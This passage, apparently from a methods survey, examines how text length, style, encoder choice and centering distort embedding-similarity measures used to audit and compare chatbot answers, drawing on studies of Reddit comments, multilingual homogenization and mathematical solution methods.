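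The difference between missing facts and important ones is especially clear in medical summaries. In *OmitEHR*, Lin, Welch and colleagues (2026) trained a model on 5,000 hospital admissions to predict which sentences in a patient's record a clinician would include in a summary. The model uses embeddings to rank the sentences, but a language model then checks whether a new summary covers the top 100. Two clinicians reviewed up to ten suspected omissions for each of 25 summaries, and at least one of them confirmed an average of 5.6 per summary. When a language model judged importance instead, the average was 3.3.

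Political questions have no comparable archive of expert answers. An auditor could collect the claims that several chatbots make about a topic, have people remove the false and trivial ones, and check each answer against the claims that remain. This list would still lack any fact that all the chatbots leave out, unless the auditor added claims from outside sources.

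## How text length and style change the distance

An answer that leaves out facts is usually shorter too, and embeddings respond to length as well as to the missing facts. The most detailed study of the length effect, *Embedding Cosine Measures Text Length Before It Measures Homogenization* (Liu and Shu, 2026), uses comments people posted on Reddit. It re-examines an earlier study by Liu, which found that conservative comments became more alike after ChatGPT appeared while liberal ones changed much less. Liu and Shu conclude that most of this contrast came from the length of the comments.

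### A change in length that looked like a change in opinion

The data are 6.06 million comments from 2019 to 2025 on two forums, r/AskConservatives and r/AskALiberal. For each political group and month, the original study averaged the cosine similarity over all pairs of comments. For $n$ embeddings $\mathbf{x}_1,\dots,\mathbf{x}_n$ of length 1, this homogeneity is

$$H=\frac{1}{n(n-1)}\sum_{i\neq j}\mathbf{x}_i\cdot\mathbf{x}_j,$$

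so the average embedding distance is $1-H$. If $\mathbf{m}$ is the mean of the embeddings, all the products together, including each vector's product with itself, add up to $n^2\|\mathbf{m}\|^2$. Removing the $n$ self-products, which all equal 1, gives

$$H=\frac{n\|\mathbf{m}\|^2-1}{n-1}=\|\mathbf{m}\|^2-\frac{1-\|\mathbf{m}\|^2}{n-1}.$$

With 3,000 comments and a homogeneity of 0.924, the last term is about 0.00003, so $H$ is almost exactly the squared length of the mean vector. Anything the embeddings have in common lengthens that vector and raises $H$, even if it has nothing to do with what the comments say.

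The original study used DeBERTa-v3, a language model not trained for sentence similarity. It places longer comments closer to the average direction of the corpus, so $H$ rises when people write more. On r/AskConservatives, the average length of right-leaning users' comments fell from 109 words in 2019 to 61 in 2022, then stayed about the same. $H$ fell and levelled off with comment length. The original study had fitted a straight line to the monthly values of $H$ before December 2022 and extended it. The line kept falling while $H$ stayed level, so the later values were above the line by 0.0081. This made it look as if comments had started to become more uniform just after ChatGPT's release.

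Liu had confirmed the result with several statistical designs, including matching and three time scales. But these designs all used the same series of $H$, so their agreement couldn't show whether $H$ measured the right thing. A simpler check would have raised doubts, because the contrast between conservatives and liberals is no longer significant ($p=0.18$) when the trend is estimated only from 2021 and 2022, after most of the shortening.

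### Truncation, placebo and simulation

To measure the effect of length directly, Liu and Shu cut each of 20,000 comments of at least 150 words to its first 10, 20, 40, 80 or 150 words. They repeated the test with two encoders trained for similarity, BGE-base and all-mpnet-base-v2 (mpnet).

| Encoder | Mean cosine at 10 words | Mean cosine at 150 words | Change in mean distance |
|---|---|---|---|
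| DeBERTa-v3 | 0.904 | 0.968 | 0.096 to 0.032 |
| BGE-base | 0.452 | 0.612 | 0.548 to 0.388 |
| mpnet | Between 0.125 and 0.151 at every length | | No steady trend |

Under DeBERTa, mean cosine rises by 0.064, eight times the reported break. BGE's rise is larger in absolute terms, so similarity training doesn't necessarily prevent this effect. Liu and Shu describe the content as fixed, which is only partly true, because the first ten words of a comment contain much less content than the first 150. The test shows that longer excerpts have more similar embeddings, but not whether word count or the additional content is responsible.

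They ran a placebo test to measure how much of the published result length alone could produce. They replaced every comment with a random one of similar length, drawn from both forums and all months, and repeated the original analysis. This removes any connection with the original group, period or topic but keeps the distribution of lengths. Over fifty repetitions, the contrast between conservatives and liberals averaged 0.0072, which is 81% of the 0.0089 found with the real comments. After they removed the part of the series that the placebo predicted, the remainder was not significant ($p=0.48$).

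Short comments may also differ from long ones in content, and in the placebo that difference would look like an effect of length. Liu and Shu therefore built a simulation from a single pool of 8,000 long comments. For each group and month, they drew 1,000 comments from the pool and cut them to lengths drawn from that group's real comments in that month, so the simulated groups differed in topics and authors only by chance. The simulation still reproduced 78% of the contrast under DeBERTa. It reproduced nearly all of the contrast under BGE and mpnet, but the contrast in the real data wasn't significant with those encoders, so Liu probably wouldn't have reported a break using either one.

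Liu and Shu also divided $H$ among the principal directions of the embeddings, which are perpendicular directions ordered by how much of the vectors' squared length they account for. Under DeBERTa, the first direction accounts for 0.0065 of the 0.0089 contrast, and its monthly values have a correlation of 0.78 with log text length. These results are better evidence that text length affects $H$ than the first direction's 99.9% share of $H$. $H$ is nearly the squared length of the mean vector, and when embeddings crowd together, the first direction usually lies close to that mean. The share is therefore high even under mpnet, at 94.4%, although text length has little effect on mpnet's $H$.

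### The same error on Stack Exchange

On Stack Exchange, a network of question-and-answer sites, answers got longer instead. Liu and Shu analysed 575,000 answers from eight sites. On the two largest technical sites, Super User and Unix & Linux, DeBERTa's $H$ jumped by about 1.6 standard deviations of its monthly values after ChatGPT's release. Answers had grown from 103 to 109 words on one site and from 95 to 110 on the other. The length placebo produced jumps of 1.90 and 2.09 standard deviations, slightly more than the real ones, so the change in length was enough to account for the whole increase in similarity. Even six extra words could matter because the monthly averages are so stable.

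The direction of the error is hard to predict. On these answers, BGE's $H$ hardly changed with length, although it had risen steeply on Reddit. mpnet's $H$ fell with length up to about 40 words. An evaluator therefore has to run the truncation test on the texts being evaluated.

Liu and Shu then reviewed 31 studies that use embedding similarity to measure how uniform or varied texts are. They judged ten to have at least a medium risk of this error. Half of the twelve studies that compared periods were at risk, but none of the fourteen that used a similarity encoder or a commercial embedding service to compare groups at one time. The ratings reflect only a study's design, so a study at risk may still be right. Comparisons of chatbots would mostly fall into the safer category, which is somewhat reassuring. However, each chatbot tends to write at a consistent length, whereas randomly assigning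 people to groups should make their usual lengths similar across groups.

### Length groups work better than centering

To correct for length, Liu and Shu prefer to sort comments into five groups by word count, with limits at 15, 28, 47 and 86 words, compute $H$ within each group, and average the five values with equal weight. This reduced the DeBERTa contrast from 3.96 standard deviations ($p=0.021$) to 1.09 ($p=0.26$). With mpnet and all 6.06 million comments, the corrected contrast was 0.00. Some effect of length can remain, particularly in the top group, which has no upper limit.

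Researchers often try centering instead, which means subtracting the corpus's average embedding from every vector to remove the component that all texts share, then rescaling each vector to length 1. But centering did not remove the effect of text length with DeBERTa. In the truncation test, mean cosine after centering was 0.337 at ten words, 0.026 at forty and 0.321 at 150. Very short and very long comments each seem to cluster in their own region, away from the overall mean.

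Centering can also reverse a real effect. Liu and Shu re-analysed an experiment by Doshi and Hauser in which some writers received a story idea from a language model. With all three encoders, stories by writers who received one idea were more alike than stories by unaided writers, but after centering and rescaling they appeared less alike, by 0.23 to 0.39 standard deviations.

The cause is the rescaling. Suppose that each embedding is the overall mean plus an offset shared by its group plus an individual part, and that the individual parts are perpendicular to one another and to everything else. Let the aided group have an offset of length 0.1 and individual parts of length 0.4, and the unaided group 0.2 and 0.5. (If two thirds of the stories are aided, as was roughly the case, the unaided group's offset has to be twice as long for the overall mean to balance.) Before centering, two aided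 stories have an embedding distance of $0.4^2=0.16$ and two unaided ones $0.5^2=0.25$, so the aided stories are more alike. After centering and rescaling, the cosines are

$$\frac{0.1^2}{0.1^2+0.4^2}\approx0.06\qquad\text{and}\qquad\frac{0.2^2}{0.2^2+0.5^2}\approx0.14,$$

and the unaided stories look more alike. The same could happen to an auditor who centres on the average of a pool of chatbots, because the most typical chatbots contribute most to that average. Subtracting the mean without rescaling does no harm to straight-line distances, since it moves every point by the same amount.

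### Length or a mixture of topics?

Liu and Shu treat length as the reason long texts have similar embeddings, in line with earlier work. *Length-Induced Embedding Collapse in Transformer-based Models* (2024) attributes this similarity to the attention mechanism, which smooths out differences within a text more strongly as the text gets longer. Gao, Xu and colleagues (2026) argue instead, in *Pooling and Semantic Shift*, that the similarity arises mainly because each long text mixes different subjects, which pooling averages together.

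Their main experiment lengthens sentences in three ways: repeating a sentence up to ten times, joining it to the sentences that follow it, or joining it to random sentences from the same corpus. Repetition adds words without adding meaning. On a corpus of paper abstracts, using BGE-large, repetition lowered the average distance between texts only slowly. Joining random sentences lowered it about three times as much, and joining neighbouring sentences fell in between. Repetition almost never changed which text was nearest to a given sentence, but after either kind of joining, the nearest text stayed the same in only about 70% of cases or fewer.

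Gao and colleagues prove that pooling random selections of vectors lowers their average distance. For dot products, however, the proven reduction is at most $1/n$ for $n$ texts with positive average similarity, which is negligible in a large corpus. Most of the effect comes from rescaling. Averaging unlike sentences produces a short vector, and restoring it to length 1 magnifies what the texts share. If any two different sentences have cosine $c$, two texts that average $k$ different sentences each have a cosine of

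$$\frac{kc}{1+(k-1)c}.$$

For $c=0.5$, the cosine between two texts rises from 0.5 when each is a single sentence to 0.91 when each has ten different sentences. If each text repeats one sentence ten times, the cosine stays at 0.5.

The experiment is good evidence that mixing matters more than word count, although repetition still had some effect. It also explains the truncation test, because a longer excerpt usually contains more distinct points. Length still matters to evaluators because longer texts tend to mix more points in ordinary writing, so length predicts the error even if it isn't the direct cause. Gao and colleagues' measure of mixing, semantic shift, also depends on length. It multiplies the average distance between a text's sentences by the sum of the distances between neighbouring sentences, and that sum grows with every sentence added.

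Matching answers by word count may not be enough, because answers of the same length can mix content to different degrees. For example, one 300-word answer might develop a single argument while another lists ten considerations. An auditor could also compare the spread of sentence embeddings within each answer.

### Changing the style and keeping the content

Chatbots also differ in style, which Arbabi and Kerschbaum suggested might explain their audit's false positives. In *Focus On Facts* (Adeola, 2026), a language model wrote two versions of each source text. One had the same facts in a different style, and the other was nearly identical but had one fact changed, such as a magnesium surface becoming a beryllium surface. With a small recent encoder, the restyled versions had an average cosine similarity of 0.827 to the originals and the false versions 0.992, so changing the style moved the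 embedding about twenty times as far as changing the fact. The false version was closer to the original in 99.6% of 8,327 tests.

Length accounts for some of this gap. The restyled texts averaged 574 words and the originals 116. In the quarter of cases where the rewrite expanded the text least, the false version's cosine similarity to the original was 0.119 higher than the rewrite's. In the quarter where it expanded the text most, the difference was 0.217. Even the least expanded rewrites could be more than three times as long as the originals, so the test can't separate style from length. People also didn't check that the rewrites kept all the facts.

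On a separate collection of texts rewritten in various styles, versions of the same text had an average cosine similarity of 0.79. The encoder still placed a text closer to its restyled version than to a different text in 99.9% of tests. Style therefore matters little when the texts are about different things, but the average distance of 0.21 between versions is large when all the texts answer one question. Adeola then fine-tuned the encoder to ignore style, which raised the average similarity to 0.96. On another benchmark, the fine-tuning also raised the average similarity of contradictory sentence pairs from 0.30 to 0.80 and reduced the gap between these pairs and pairs in which one sentence implies the other, so the encoder became worse at separating contradictions.

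In *Embedding Style Beyond Topics*, Icard, Zve and colleagues (2025) varied the topic and style of literary texts independently. They used Raymond Queneau's retellings of one bus journey in many styles and Félix Fénéon's short news items, which cover many subjects in one style. They also had GPT-4o rewrite Queneau's texts in Fénéon's style and Fénéon's items in Queneau's styles. They then measured how widely each set of 73 texts spread around its centre under 12 encoders. Topic generally had a larger effect than style. When the topic was fixed, as it is when chatbots answer the same prompt, varying the style increased the spread under eight encoders in French but only five in English.

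The English result may partly reflect length, because the English prompt limited GPT-4o to fewer than 30 words when it imposed the uniform style. Icard and colleagues also compressed the embeddings to two dimensions before measuring distances, so their results don't show how much style changes the cosine between embeddings. In a follow-up, *Measuring Embedding Sensitivity to Authorial Style in French* (2026), three language models rewrote 96 versions of a bus story in the style of Proust, Céline and Yourcenar. Features of style correlated only weakly with the spread of the embeddings, at 0.175 or below. The strongest correlation was with the density of names of people and places, which is arguably a difference in content.

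Changing the author can also shift an embedding when the content stays the same. Huang, Bi and colleagues (2026), in *Relevance Supervision Can Teach Neural Retrievers to Prefer LLM-Generated Text*, compared human-written passages from 14 collections with versions rewritten by a language model. Five search encoders trained on human relevance labels tended to rank the rewritten passages higher in every collection, while general-purpose encoders had mixed preferences. Lengthening the rewritten passages did not reverse the search encoders' preference. The difference between the two versions' embeddings pointed in a similar direction across collections. Individual chatbots may have consistent shifts too, but the study compared language models with people, so it doesn't show how large such shifts are between chatbots.

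The best evidence on register comes from search queries. In *Out of Style*, Cao, Bhandari and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o mini make questions less formal without changing their meaning. In one dataset, the share of searches that found a passage with the answer among the top five results fell by 40% with one encoder and 16% with another. The informal questions were also about 14 tokens longer, but typing errors, which left the length almost unchanged, still reduced success by an average of 22% and 15% for the two encoders. These figures may understate the effect, because Cao and colleagues discarded rewrites whose cosine similarity to the original question was below 0.7.

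There is less evidence on formatting. *Practical RAG Evaluation* (2025) found that capital letters, punctuation and accents had small effects in searches for authors' names, but that adding conversational text lowered cosine similarity by 20–40%. In *One Word Is Not Enough* (2025), spaces around single words changed some encoders' scores but not others'. Neither experiment covers headings, bullet points or bold type, the formatting most likely to distinguish one chatbot's answers from another's. An auditor can easily test their effect by removing the formatting from every answer and recomputing the distances.

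### What unequal lengths do to a comparison of models

Chatbots differ considerably in how long their answers typically are. In *Geometric Metrics and LLMs* (2025), six models given the same writing task averaged from 159 to 279 words. The distance between a short answer and a long one may partly reflect this difference in length. Length may also affect comparisons of how uniform two groups of answers are. The group with longer answers may appear more uniform, even if all the answers within each group are the same length.

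The averaging model from the discussion of Gao and colleagues illustrates both. Suppose that any two different sentences have a cosine similarity of 0.5, whether or not they come from the same answer, so that no chatbot has a distinctive position. The embedding distance between two answers then depends only on how many sentences each answer has.

| | 5 sentences | 10 sentences | 20 sentences |
|---|---|---|---|
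| 5 sentences | 0.167 | 0.130 | 0.109 |
| 10 sentences | 0.130 | 0.091 | 0.070 |
| 20 sentences | 0.109 | 0.070 | 0.048 |

Differences in length can create a deviation or hide one. If seven chatbots write twenty sentences and one writes five, the short writer's average distance from the others is 0.109, more than double their distance from one another (0.048). That ratio is similar to DeepSeek-R1's on the China questions in Arbabi and Kerschbaum's audit. If one chatbot writes twenty sentences and seven write five, the long writer is closer to the others (0.109) than they are to one another (0.167).

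The evidence is much stronger for groups of texts that differ in typical length than for pairs of unequal length. Liu and Shu's truncation test compares texts of one length with each other, then does the same at another length, and their Reddit and Stack Exchange results concern changes in a group's typical length. The evidence on unequal pairs comes mainly from Adeola's expanded rewrites, which also changed style, and Lee and colleagues' deletion experiments, which removed content. In the averaging model, an unequal pair is never farther apart than two answers of the shorter length, but a real encoder that represents length itself could place the pair farther apart. None of these studies measured distances between different chatbots' answers to the same prompt.

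Researchers who study the diversity of generated text have tried several controls. *Diverse, not Short* (2025) ranks each text's diversity score only against texts of the same length. *Improving Diversity in LLM Short Story Generation* (2026) uses a penalty in training to keep a model's average output length constant. An auditor can't retrain a commercial chatbot, but can collect several answers to each prompt and use a measure that Liu and Shu applied to the two political camps. If $h_{AA}$ and $h_{BB}$ are the average cosines within each chatbot's answers and $h_{AB}$ the average between them, then

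$$D=h_{AA}+h_{BB}-2h_{AB}.$$

$D$ is approximately the squared distance between the two chatbots' average embeddings. It subtracts each chatbot's own spread, which causes most of the length effect in the table. For the chatbots writing five and twenty sentences, $D$ is only 0.004, because their cosines are 0.833, 0.952 and 0.891. When Liu and Shu computed $D$ within length groups on Reddit, it fell from 0.0145 in 2019 to 0.0018 in 2022 for the camps on r/AskConservatives, meaning they had moved closer, while a length placebo stayed below 0.001. So embedding distance could still detect a change between groups after they had controlled for length.

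Grouping answers by length doesn't help if one chatbot's answers are always shorter than all the others'. The auditor could instead ask the other chatbots for answers of the same length and compare those. The distance between each chatbot's normal and shortened answers would also help estimate how much length alone contributes to the distance, though a chatbot told to be brief may drop the caveats the auditor wanted to examine.

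## Whether the result depends on the embedding model

Embedding models respond differently to length and to opposed opinions, so a result that appears with only one of them may reflect that embedding model more than the answers. An evaluator can check by recomputing the distances with another embedding model. In *The Multilingual Artificial Hivemind*, Davey, Adelöw and colleagues (2026) did this unusually thoroughly. They asked whether language models' answers are more alike than people's in 13 languages, and compared the results from three embedding models with those from a measure that uses none.

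### Similar compared with what?

For *Artificial Hivemind* (2025), Jiang, Chai and colleagues gave more than 70 models 100 open-ended requests, such as one for a metaphor about time, and sampled 50 answers to each request from each model. They embedded the English answers with OpenAI's text-embedding-3-small. For 79% of the combinations of model and request, the average cosine similarity among the model's own answers exceeded 0.8. Answers from two different models had an average similarity between 0.71 and 0.82, depending on the pair of models. The researchers reported that randomly paired answers score between 0.1 and 0.2, but they collected no answers from people for comparison.

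Random pairs mostly answer different requests, so almost any two answers to the same request will look similar by comparison. In *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) sought a stricter baseline by taking the original answers of 43 of the models and comparing answers to the same request that express different ideas, such as time as a river and time as a thief. The median cosine similarity was 0.72 when they separated ideas by clustering the embeddings, and 0.70 when a language model labelled the ideas from the text alone. Between 20% and 32% of these pairs exceeded 0.8. In the original study, 61.2% of pairs exceeded 0.8 even with a sampling method meant to increase variety, so some convergence remains.

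The stricter reference also varies by request, from 0.26 to 0.90 with clustered ideas, so no single threshold for "the same idea" can work across requests, even with one encoder. Within a request, cosine only modestly predicted whether two answers shared a labelled idea (median AUROC 0.727).

### The gap between one model and two people

Davey and colleagues used people's answers as the reference. Their prompts come from OpenAssistant2, a collection of conversations that volunteers wrote, and include 30 prompts in each language with at least three human answers. They sampled 50 answers to each prompt from each of 23 open-weight models, for a total of 448,500. The homogenization gap is

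$$g=\overline{\cos}(\text{two answers from one model})-\overline{\cos}(\text{answers from two people}).$$

With text-embedding-3-small, the two averages are 0.857 and 0.657, a gap of 0.200. The comparison is uneven because it sets one model against several authors. A person can't answer a question 50 times as if for the first time. Davey and colleagues defend the choice by arguing that most people hear from many others but consult the same model.

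They also report an average similarity of 0.750 between answers from different models, which splits the gap into two parts:

$$0.200=\underbrace{(0.857-0.750)}_{0.107}+\underbrace{(0.750-0.657)}_{0.093}.$$

More than half of the gap exists because a model resembles itself more than it resembles other models. Only the remaining 0.093 comes from comparing different models with different people, which is the relevant comparison for studying disagreement between chatbots. Davey and colleagues computed that part with text-embedding-3-small alone, so their robustness test covers only the full gap.

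### Two more encoders and a count of shared characters

For that test they embedded all the answers again with BGE-M3 and Qwen3-Embedding-0.6B. BGE-M3 is based on XLM-R, an older multilingual encoder, and is unrelated to the tested models. Qwen3-Embedding is related to the Qwen3 models, one of the five families tested. For the encoder-free measure, they computed the Jaccard overlap of two answers' four-character sequences (4-grams) instead of their words, which works for Chinese and Japanese because it doesn't need spaces between words.

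The "relative distance" column below divides the distance between a model's own answers by the distance between people's answers.

| Measure | One model | Two people | Gap | Relative distance | Rank correlation with first row |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| text-embedding-3-small | 0.857 | 0.657 | 0.200 | 0.42 | |
| BGE-M3 | 0.870 | 0.727 | 0.143 | 0.48 | 0.92 |
| BGE-M3, first 500 characters | 0.857 | 0.723 | 0.134 | 0.52 | 0.91 |
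| Qwen3-Embedding-0.6B | 0.866 | 0.666 | 0.200 | 0.40 | 0.93 |
| 4-gram overlap | 0.275 | 0.133 | 0.141 | 0.84 | 0.71 |
| 4-gram overlap, first 500 characters | 0.268 | 0.130 | 0.138 | 0.84 | 0.72 |

The average gap is positive in all 13 languages under every measure, although the 4-gram gap in Basque is only 0.001. With 23 models and 13 languages, there are 299 model-language pairs, and BGE-M3 gives a positive gap in 285 of them. The sign of the gap matches the sign from text-embedding-3-small in 98.3% of pairs for BGE-M3 and 97.7% for 4-gram overlap.

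These percentages overstate how closely the measures agree, because the gap is positive in nearly every cell. It is above zero in 290 cells under text-embedding-3-small and in 283 under the 4-gram overlap, and two unrelated measures with those totals would have the same sign in about 92% of cells. The negative cells are more informative. The published counts imply that all nine cells with a negative gap under text-embedding-3-small are also negative under BGE-M3 and the 4-gram overlap.

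Some of that apparent variety probably comes from incoherent answers. Davey and colleagues found that the smallest Gemma models produced incoherent strings in languages such as Japanese and Basque. Such answers share little meaning or wording, so all of these measures give them high diversity scores.

The test establishes the direction of a large difference between groups, but not its size. BGE-M3 gives a smaller gap mainly because it places people's answers closer together, and the relative distances differ less between encoders. With each of the three encoders, two answers from one model are about half as far apart as two people's answers, or a little less. By 4-gram overlap, they are 84% as far apart. The lower figure isn't necessarily wrong, since people can make the same point in different words, but how much more uniform models are depends on the measure.

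The ranking of cells is also uncertain, as the correlation of 0.71 suggests, and the ranking of languages is even more uncertain. Excluding Basque, the encoders' rankings of the twelve languages correlate at 0.76 to 0.85 with one another, but the correlation with the 4-gram ranking is only 0.38 and not significant. Russian has the largest gap under all three encoders but only the eighth largest by 4-gram overlap. German is tenth under text-embedding-3-small and second by 4-gram overlap. An evaluator who compared only encoders would have concluded with some confidence that models are most uniform in Russian.

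Answer length seems to have little effect on either gap. The models' answers averaged 2,337 characters and people's 585, but cutting every answer to its first 500 characters hardly changed the gaps. The cut is crude, since it shortens 80% of the models' answers and 38% of people's. Davey and colleagues also embedded the reasoning that five of the Qwen3 models write before they answer, so the first 500 characters from those models may contain no answer.

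### How encoders can agree and still be wrong

Suppose that an encoder's scores across the cells combine true differences, an error common to all encoders and an error of its own, with no correlation among the three. Let the truth account for a share $t$ of the variance and the common error for a share $s$. Then

$$r(\text{encoder},\text{encoder}')=t+s,\qquad r(\text{encoder},\text{truth})=\sqrt{t}.$$

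A correlation of 0.92 between encoders is consistent with $t=0.92$, where each encoder correlates with the truth at 0.96, and equally with $t=0.42$ and $s=0.50$, where each correlates with the truth at 0.65. Adding more encoders of the same kind would not distinguish these cases.

A measure whose errors are unrelated to the encoder's would give a lower bound on $\sqrt{t}$, because its correlation with the encoder can't exceed $\sqrt{t}$. If 4-gram overlap were such a measure, its correlation of 0.71 would mean that $\sqrt{t}$ is at least 0.71. But stock phrases and incoherent text affect both 4-gram overlap and the encoders, so their errors are partly related. Even so, the 4-gram comparison is better evidence than the second and third encoders together.

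Different encoders are likely to make the same errors because developers train most of them contrastively, often on the same data. MS MARCO, a large set of search queries with matching passages, is a standard choice. Xion and Nejdl (2026), in *Training-Induced Bias Toward LLM-Generated Content in Dense Retrieval*, measured how training on it affects an encoder's preference between human-written and machine-written text. They mixed human-written passages with Llama 2 paraphrases of them, then scored how highly each encoder ranked the correct passage of each kind. Their measure is the difference between the two scores as a percentage of their average, and a negative value means the encoder favours the machine-written version.

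The results below are for the top-ranked passage on two collections, SciFact and NQ320K.

| Encoder | SciFact, before MS MARCO | SciFact, after | NQ320K, before MS MARCO | NQ320K, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contriever | +19.9 | −25.5 | +17.7 | −22.6 |
| E5-base | −117.2 | −37.7 | +51.0 | −17.2 |
| AugTriever, TQGen+ version | −11.3 | −75.9 | −95.6 | +7.4 |
| AugTriever, All version | +8.4 | −71.4 | −91.3 | −5.3 |

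The encoders favoured machine-written text in four of the eight comparisons before this training and in seven afterwards. They came to agree because they had learned from the same data. An evaluator who tried all four only after training might have wrongly attributed the fairly consistent result to the texts. The size of the large AugTriever values on SciFact means little, because they come from very low scores (3.0 against 6.7 out of 100 for one version).

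Training on other data can shift the preference in the opposite direction. When Xion and Nejdl trained Contriever on human-written passages from NQ320K, its score on that collection rose to +96.4. When they trained it on the Llama 2 versions instead, the score fell to −49.7.

### Could a bias towards machine-written text explain the gap?

These experiments compare passages with search queries, not answers with one another. An encoder could still inflate the homogenization gap if it gave all machine-written answers something in common. Suppose that this common component has a share $m$ of each model answer's squared length and that people's answers lack it. Two answers that would otherwise have a cosine of $c$ then have a cosine of

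$$m+(1-m)c.$$

The share $m$ would have to be 0.27 to raise the similarity between people (0.657) to the similarity between different models (0.750). That seems too high for text-embedding-3-small. In Schaeffer and colleagues' data, models' answers to unrelated requests have a median cosine of only about 0.11 under this encoder, so a component present in all of them can hardly have a share above 0.11. A share of 0.11 would raise 0.657 to 0.695, about two fifths of the difference. This rough limit comes from English prompts and assumes the component is the same for every topic. A machine style that varied by topic could have a larger effect.

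An encoder might also favour text from models related to it, but there appears to be no published test of this. The nearest evidence concerns LLM judges. *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text* (2026) cites a study of four model families in which judges favoured other models from their own family by 3.4 to 8.4 points. It describes self-preference in general as small and largely due to style. The analogy is loose because judges choose between texts, while encoders only map them to vectors.

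When choosing a second encoder, it is easy to overlook whether it is related to the models being compared. Schaeffer and colleagues used an encoder from OpenAI and confirmed their clustering results with one from Google, but those two companies made nine of the 15 models in their sample. *What LLMs Think When You Don't Tell Them What to Think About?* (2026) mapped the topics that GPT-OSS, DeepSeek, Llama and Qwen models write about when left to choose. Replacing a Qwen-based encoder with a Llama-based one left the map much the same. This is mildly reassuring, because a strong bias related to model family should have moved the Qwen and Llama clusters, but the maps were compared by eye.

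Davey and colleagues have released the data for a better test. If shared ancestry between the embedding model and the language models affects the result, the gaps of the eight Qwen3 models should grow relative to those of the other 15 models when Qwen3-Embedding replaces BGE-M3. The high correlation between embedding models across cells makes a very large effect unlikely.

### Early passages and weaker languages

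Most encoders give more weight to the beginning of a text. *An Empirical Study of Position Bias in Modern Information Retrieval* tested this on two collections of 10,000 passages by comparing the embedding of each full passage with those of its beginning, middle and end.

For OpenAI's text-embedding-3-large, this 2025 study reports average cosines of 0.870, 0.745 and 0.725 on one collection and 0.898, 0.744 and 0.781 on the other. The highest value in each set is for the beginning of the text, which most of the other encoders tested also matched best. Lee and colleagues found the same tendency both when they deleted text and when they inserted irrelevant text.

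Different encoders may well have this bias for the same reason. *Positional Bias in Multimodal Embedding Models* (2025) cites earlier work that traces it to contrastive training and to writers' habit of putting the main point first. Repeating the measurement with a second encoder is therefore unlikely to reveal the bias.

The extra weight on openings matters because chatbots have characteristic openings. Qiu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens*, compared 18 models on 279 open-ended prompts with 25 measures. On their measure of opening templates, the average distance was 0.068 between answers from one model, 0.324 between models and 0.357 between random answers. The extra weight would make answers from the same model look more alike and answers from different models look less alike. This would enlarge the 0.107 part of the homogenization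 gap, and an auditor might mistake differences in habitual openings for disagreement.

Encoders also treat languages unequally. Shah, Chandak and Suri (2023) found in *The Geometry of Multilingual Language Models* that all three multilingual models they examined represented languages with little training data less well. In the search tests in *What Drives Cross-lingual Ranking?* (2025), multilingual-E5 strongly favoured documents in the language of the query, while an encoder from Nomic was the most balanced. The distance between a Chinese answer and an English one may therefore partly reflect the difference in language, to a degree that depends on the encoder.

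Davey and colleagues avoid that problem by comparing answers only within a language, but an encoder could still be less accurate in Basque than in English. Poor encoding is unlikely to be the whole reason for the small Basque gap, because the gap in 4-gram overlap, which doesn't depend on an encoder, is also smallest in Basque. They also found that the embedding gap grows with a model's skill at translating into the language. This held with all three encoders and when they compared models only within each language, so uneven encoder quality doesn't readily explain it. They did not repeat this analysis with 4-gram overlap.

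### What encoder-free checks can add

Labeling the text directly can settle questions that embeddings leave open. Jiang and colleagues plotted metaphors about time in two dimensions and saw two main clusters, one about rivers and one about weavers. Schaeffer and colleagues collected new answers, and one clustering method found between 22 and 41 clusters per topic in the full embeddings. They then had a language model record what each original answer compares time to. Rivers appeared in 90.2% of the answers and weaving in 3.3%, so one idea was dominant and many were rare, which neither the plot nor the cluster count had shown.

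Qiu, Hu and colleagues show how far the choice of measure can change a conclusion. They put every measure on a common scale,

$$N=\frac{D_{\text{random}}-D_{\text{between}}}{D_{\text{random}}-D_{\text{within}}},$$

where the three distances are between random answers, between different models' answers to one prompt, and between one model's answers to it. A value of 1 means that different models are as similar as repeated answers from one model. Embedding distance gives 0.905, the highest of the 25 measures, while BLEU, which counts shared word sequences, gives 0.341.

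The high value of $N$ depends partly on using random pairs as the reference, which lie 0.895 apart under their encoder. If the reference were instead pairs of different ideas in answer to one prompt, and these lay 0.30 apart as they do under text-embedding-3-small, $N$ would be about 0.62. Qiu, Hu and colleagues got similar results with two other encoders in a related analysis of what embeddings capture. However, across 90 pairs of answers, the main encoder's similarity scores had a correlation of only 0.417 with people's ratings of similarity in meaning. Matching the answers sentence by sentence with the same encoder raised the correlation to 0.606, so how an evaluator applies an encoder may matter more than which encoder they choose.

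The simplest check is to ask for answers that can be compared without an embedding model. Parikh (2026), in *The One-Word Census*, asked 105 models for one-word answers in 96 categories, usually eight times each, and counted exact matches. "Oak" made up 95% of the trees named. The models' answers were more concentrated than people's in 18 of the 20 categories with comparable human data, which supports the Hivemind finding. In a pilot with free-form answers, Ernie 4.5 had been the clearest outlier in content according to an embedding measure, but the distance turned out to come from its verbosity and formatting. Its one-word answers were more conventional than most models'.

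An auditor could do the same with disagreement by asking each chatbot for a one-word verdict as well as a full answer, then checking whether full answers with opposite verdicts are farther apart. But asking for one word can change the answer. When Parikh asked for a painter in one word, the models most often named Picasso, but without that limit they most often named Vincent van Gogh.

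## Different solution methods in mathematics

A one-word answer shows what a model concluded but not how it got there. Two correct solutions to a mathematical problem reach the same result but can use different methods, so they can differ in behaviour without differing in opinion. Differences in method are also easier to define than differences in framing. Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Are We Measuring Strategy or Phrasing?*, tested whether embedding distance and four other measures of diversity respond to a solution's method or mainly to its wording.

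### What counts as a different approach

Lee, Kim and colleagues say that two correct solutions differ in approach if they use meaningfully different mathematical tools (algebra or geometry), structures (an auxiliary function or direct substitution), or viewpoints (coordinates or classical geometry). Differences in wording, notation, layout and style of explanation are superficial.

One of their problems gives a triangle with sides AB = 9, BC = 12 and AC = 15, and asks for the length of CD, where D is the point on AB at which the bisector of angle C meets it. Two solutions by Qwen3-8B look similar but use different methods. Both start with the angle bisector theorem to find that AD is 5 and DB is 4, but one then applies Stewart's theorem, which relates CD to the sides and the two segments, while the other applies the law of cosines. Two further solutions share a method, putting the side lengths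 into a formula for the bisector, but are presented differently. One explains its steps in short paragraphs, while the other restates the problem and uses headings and bullet points.

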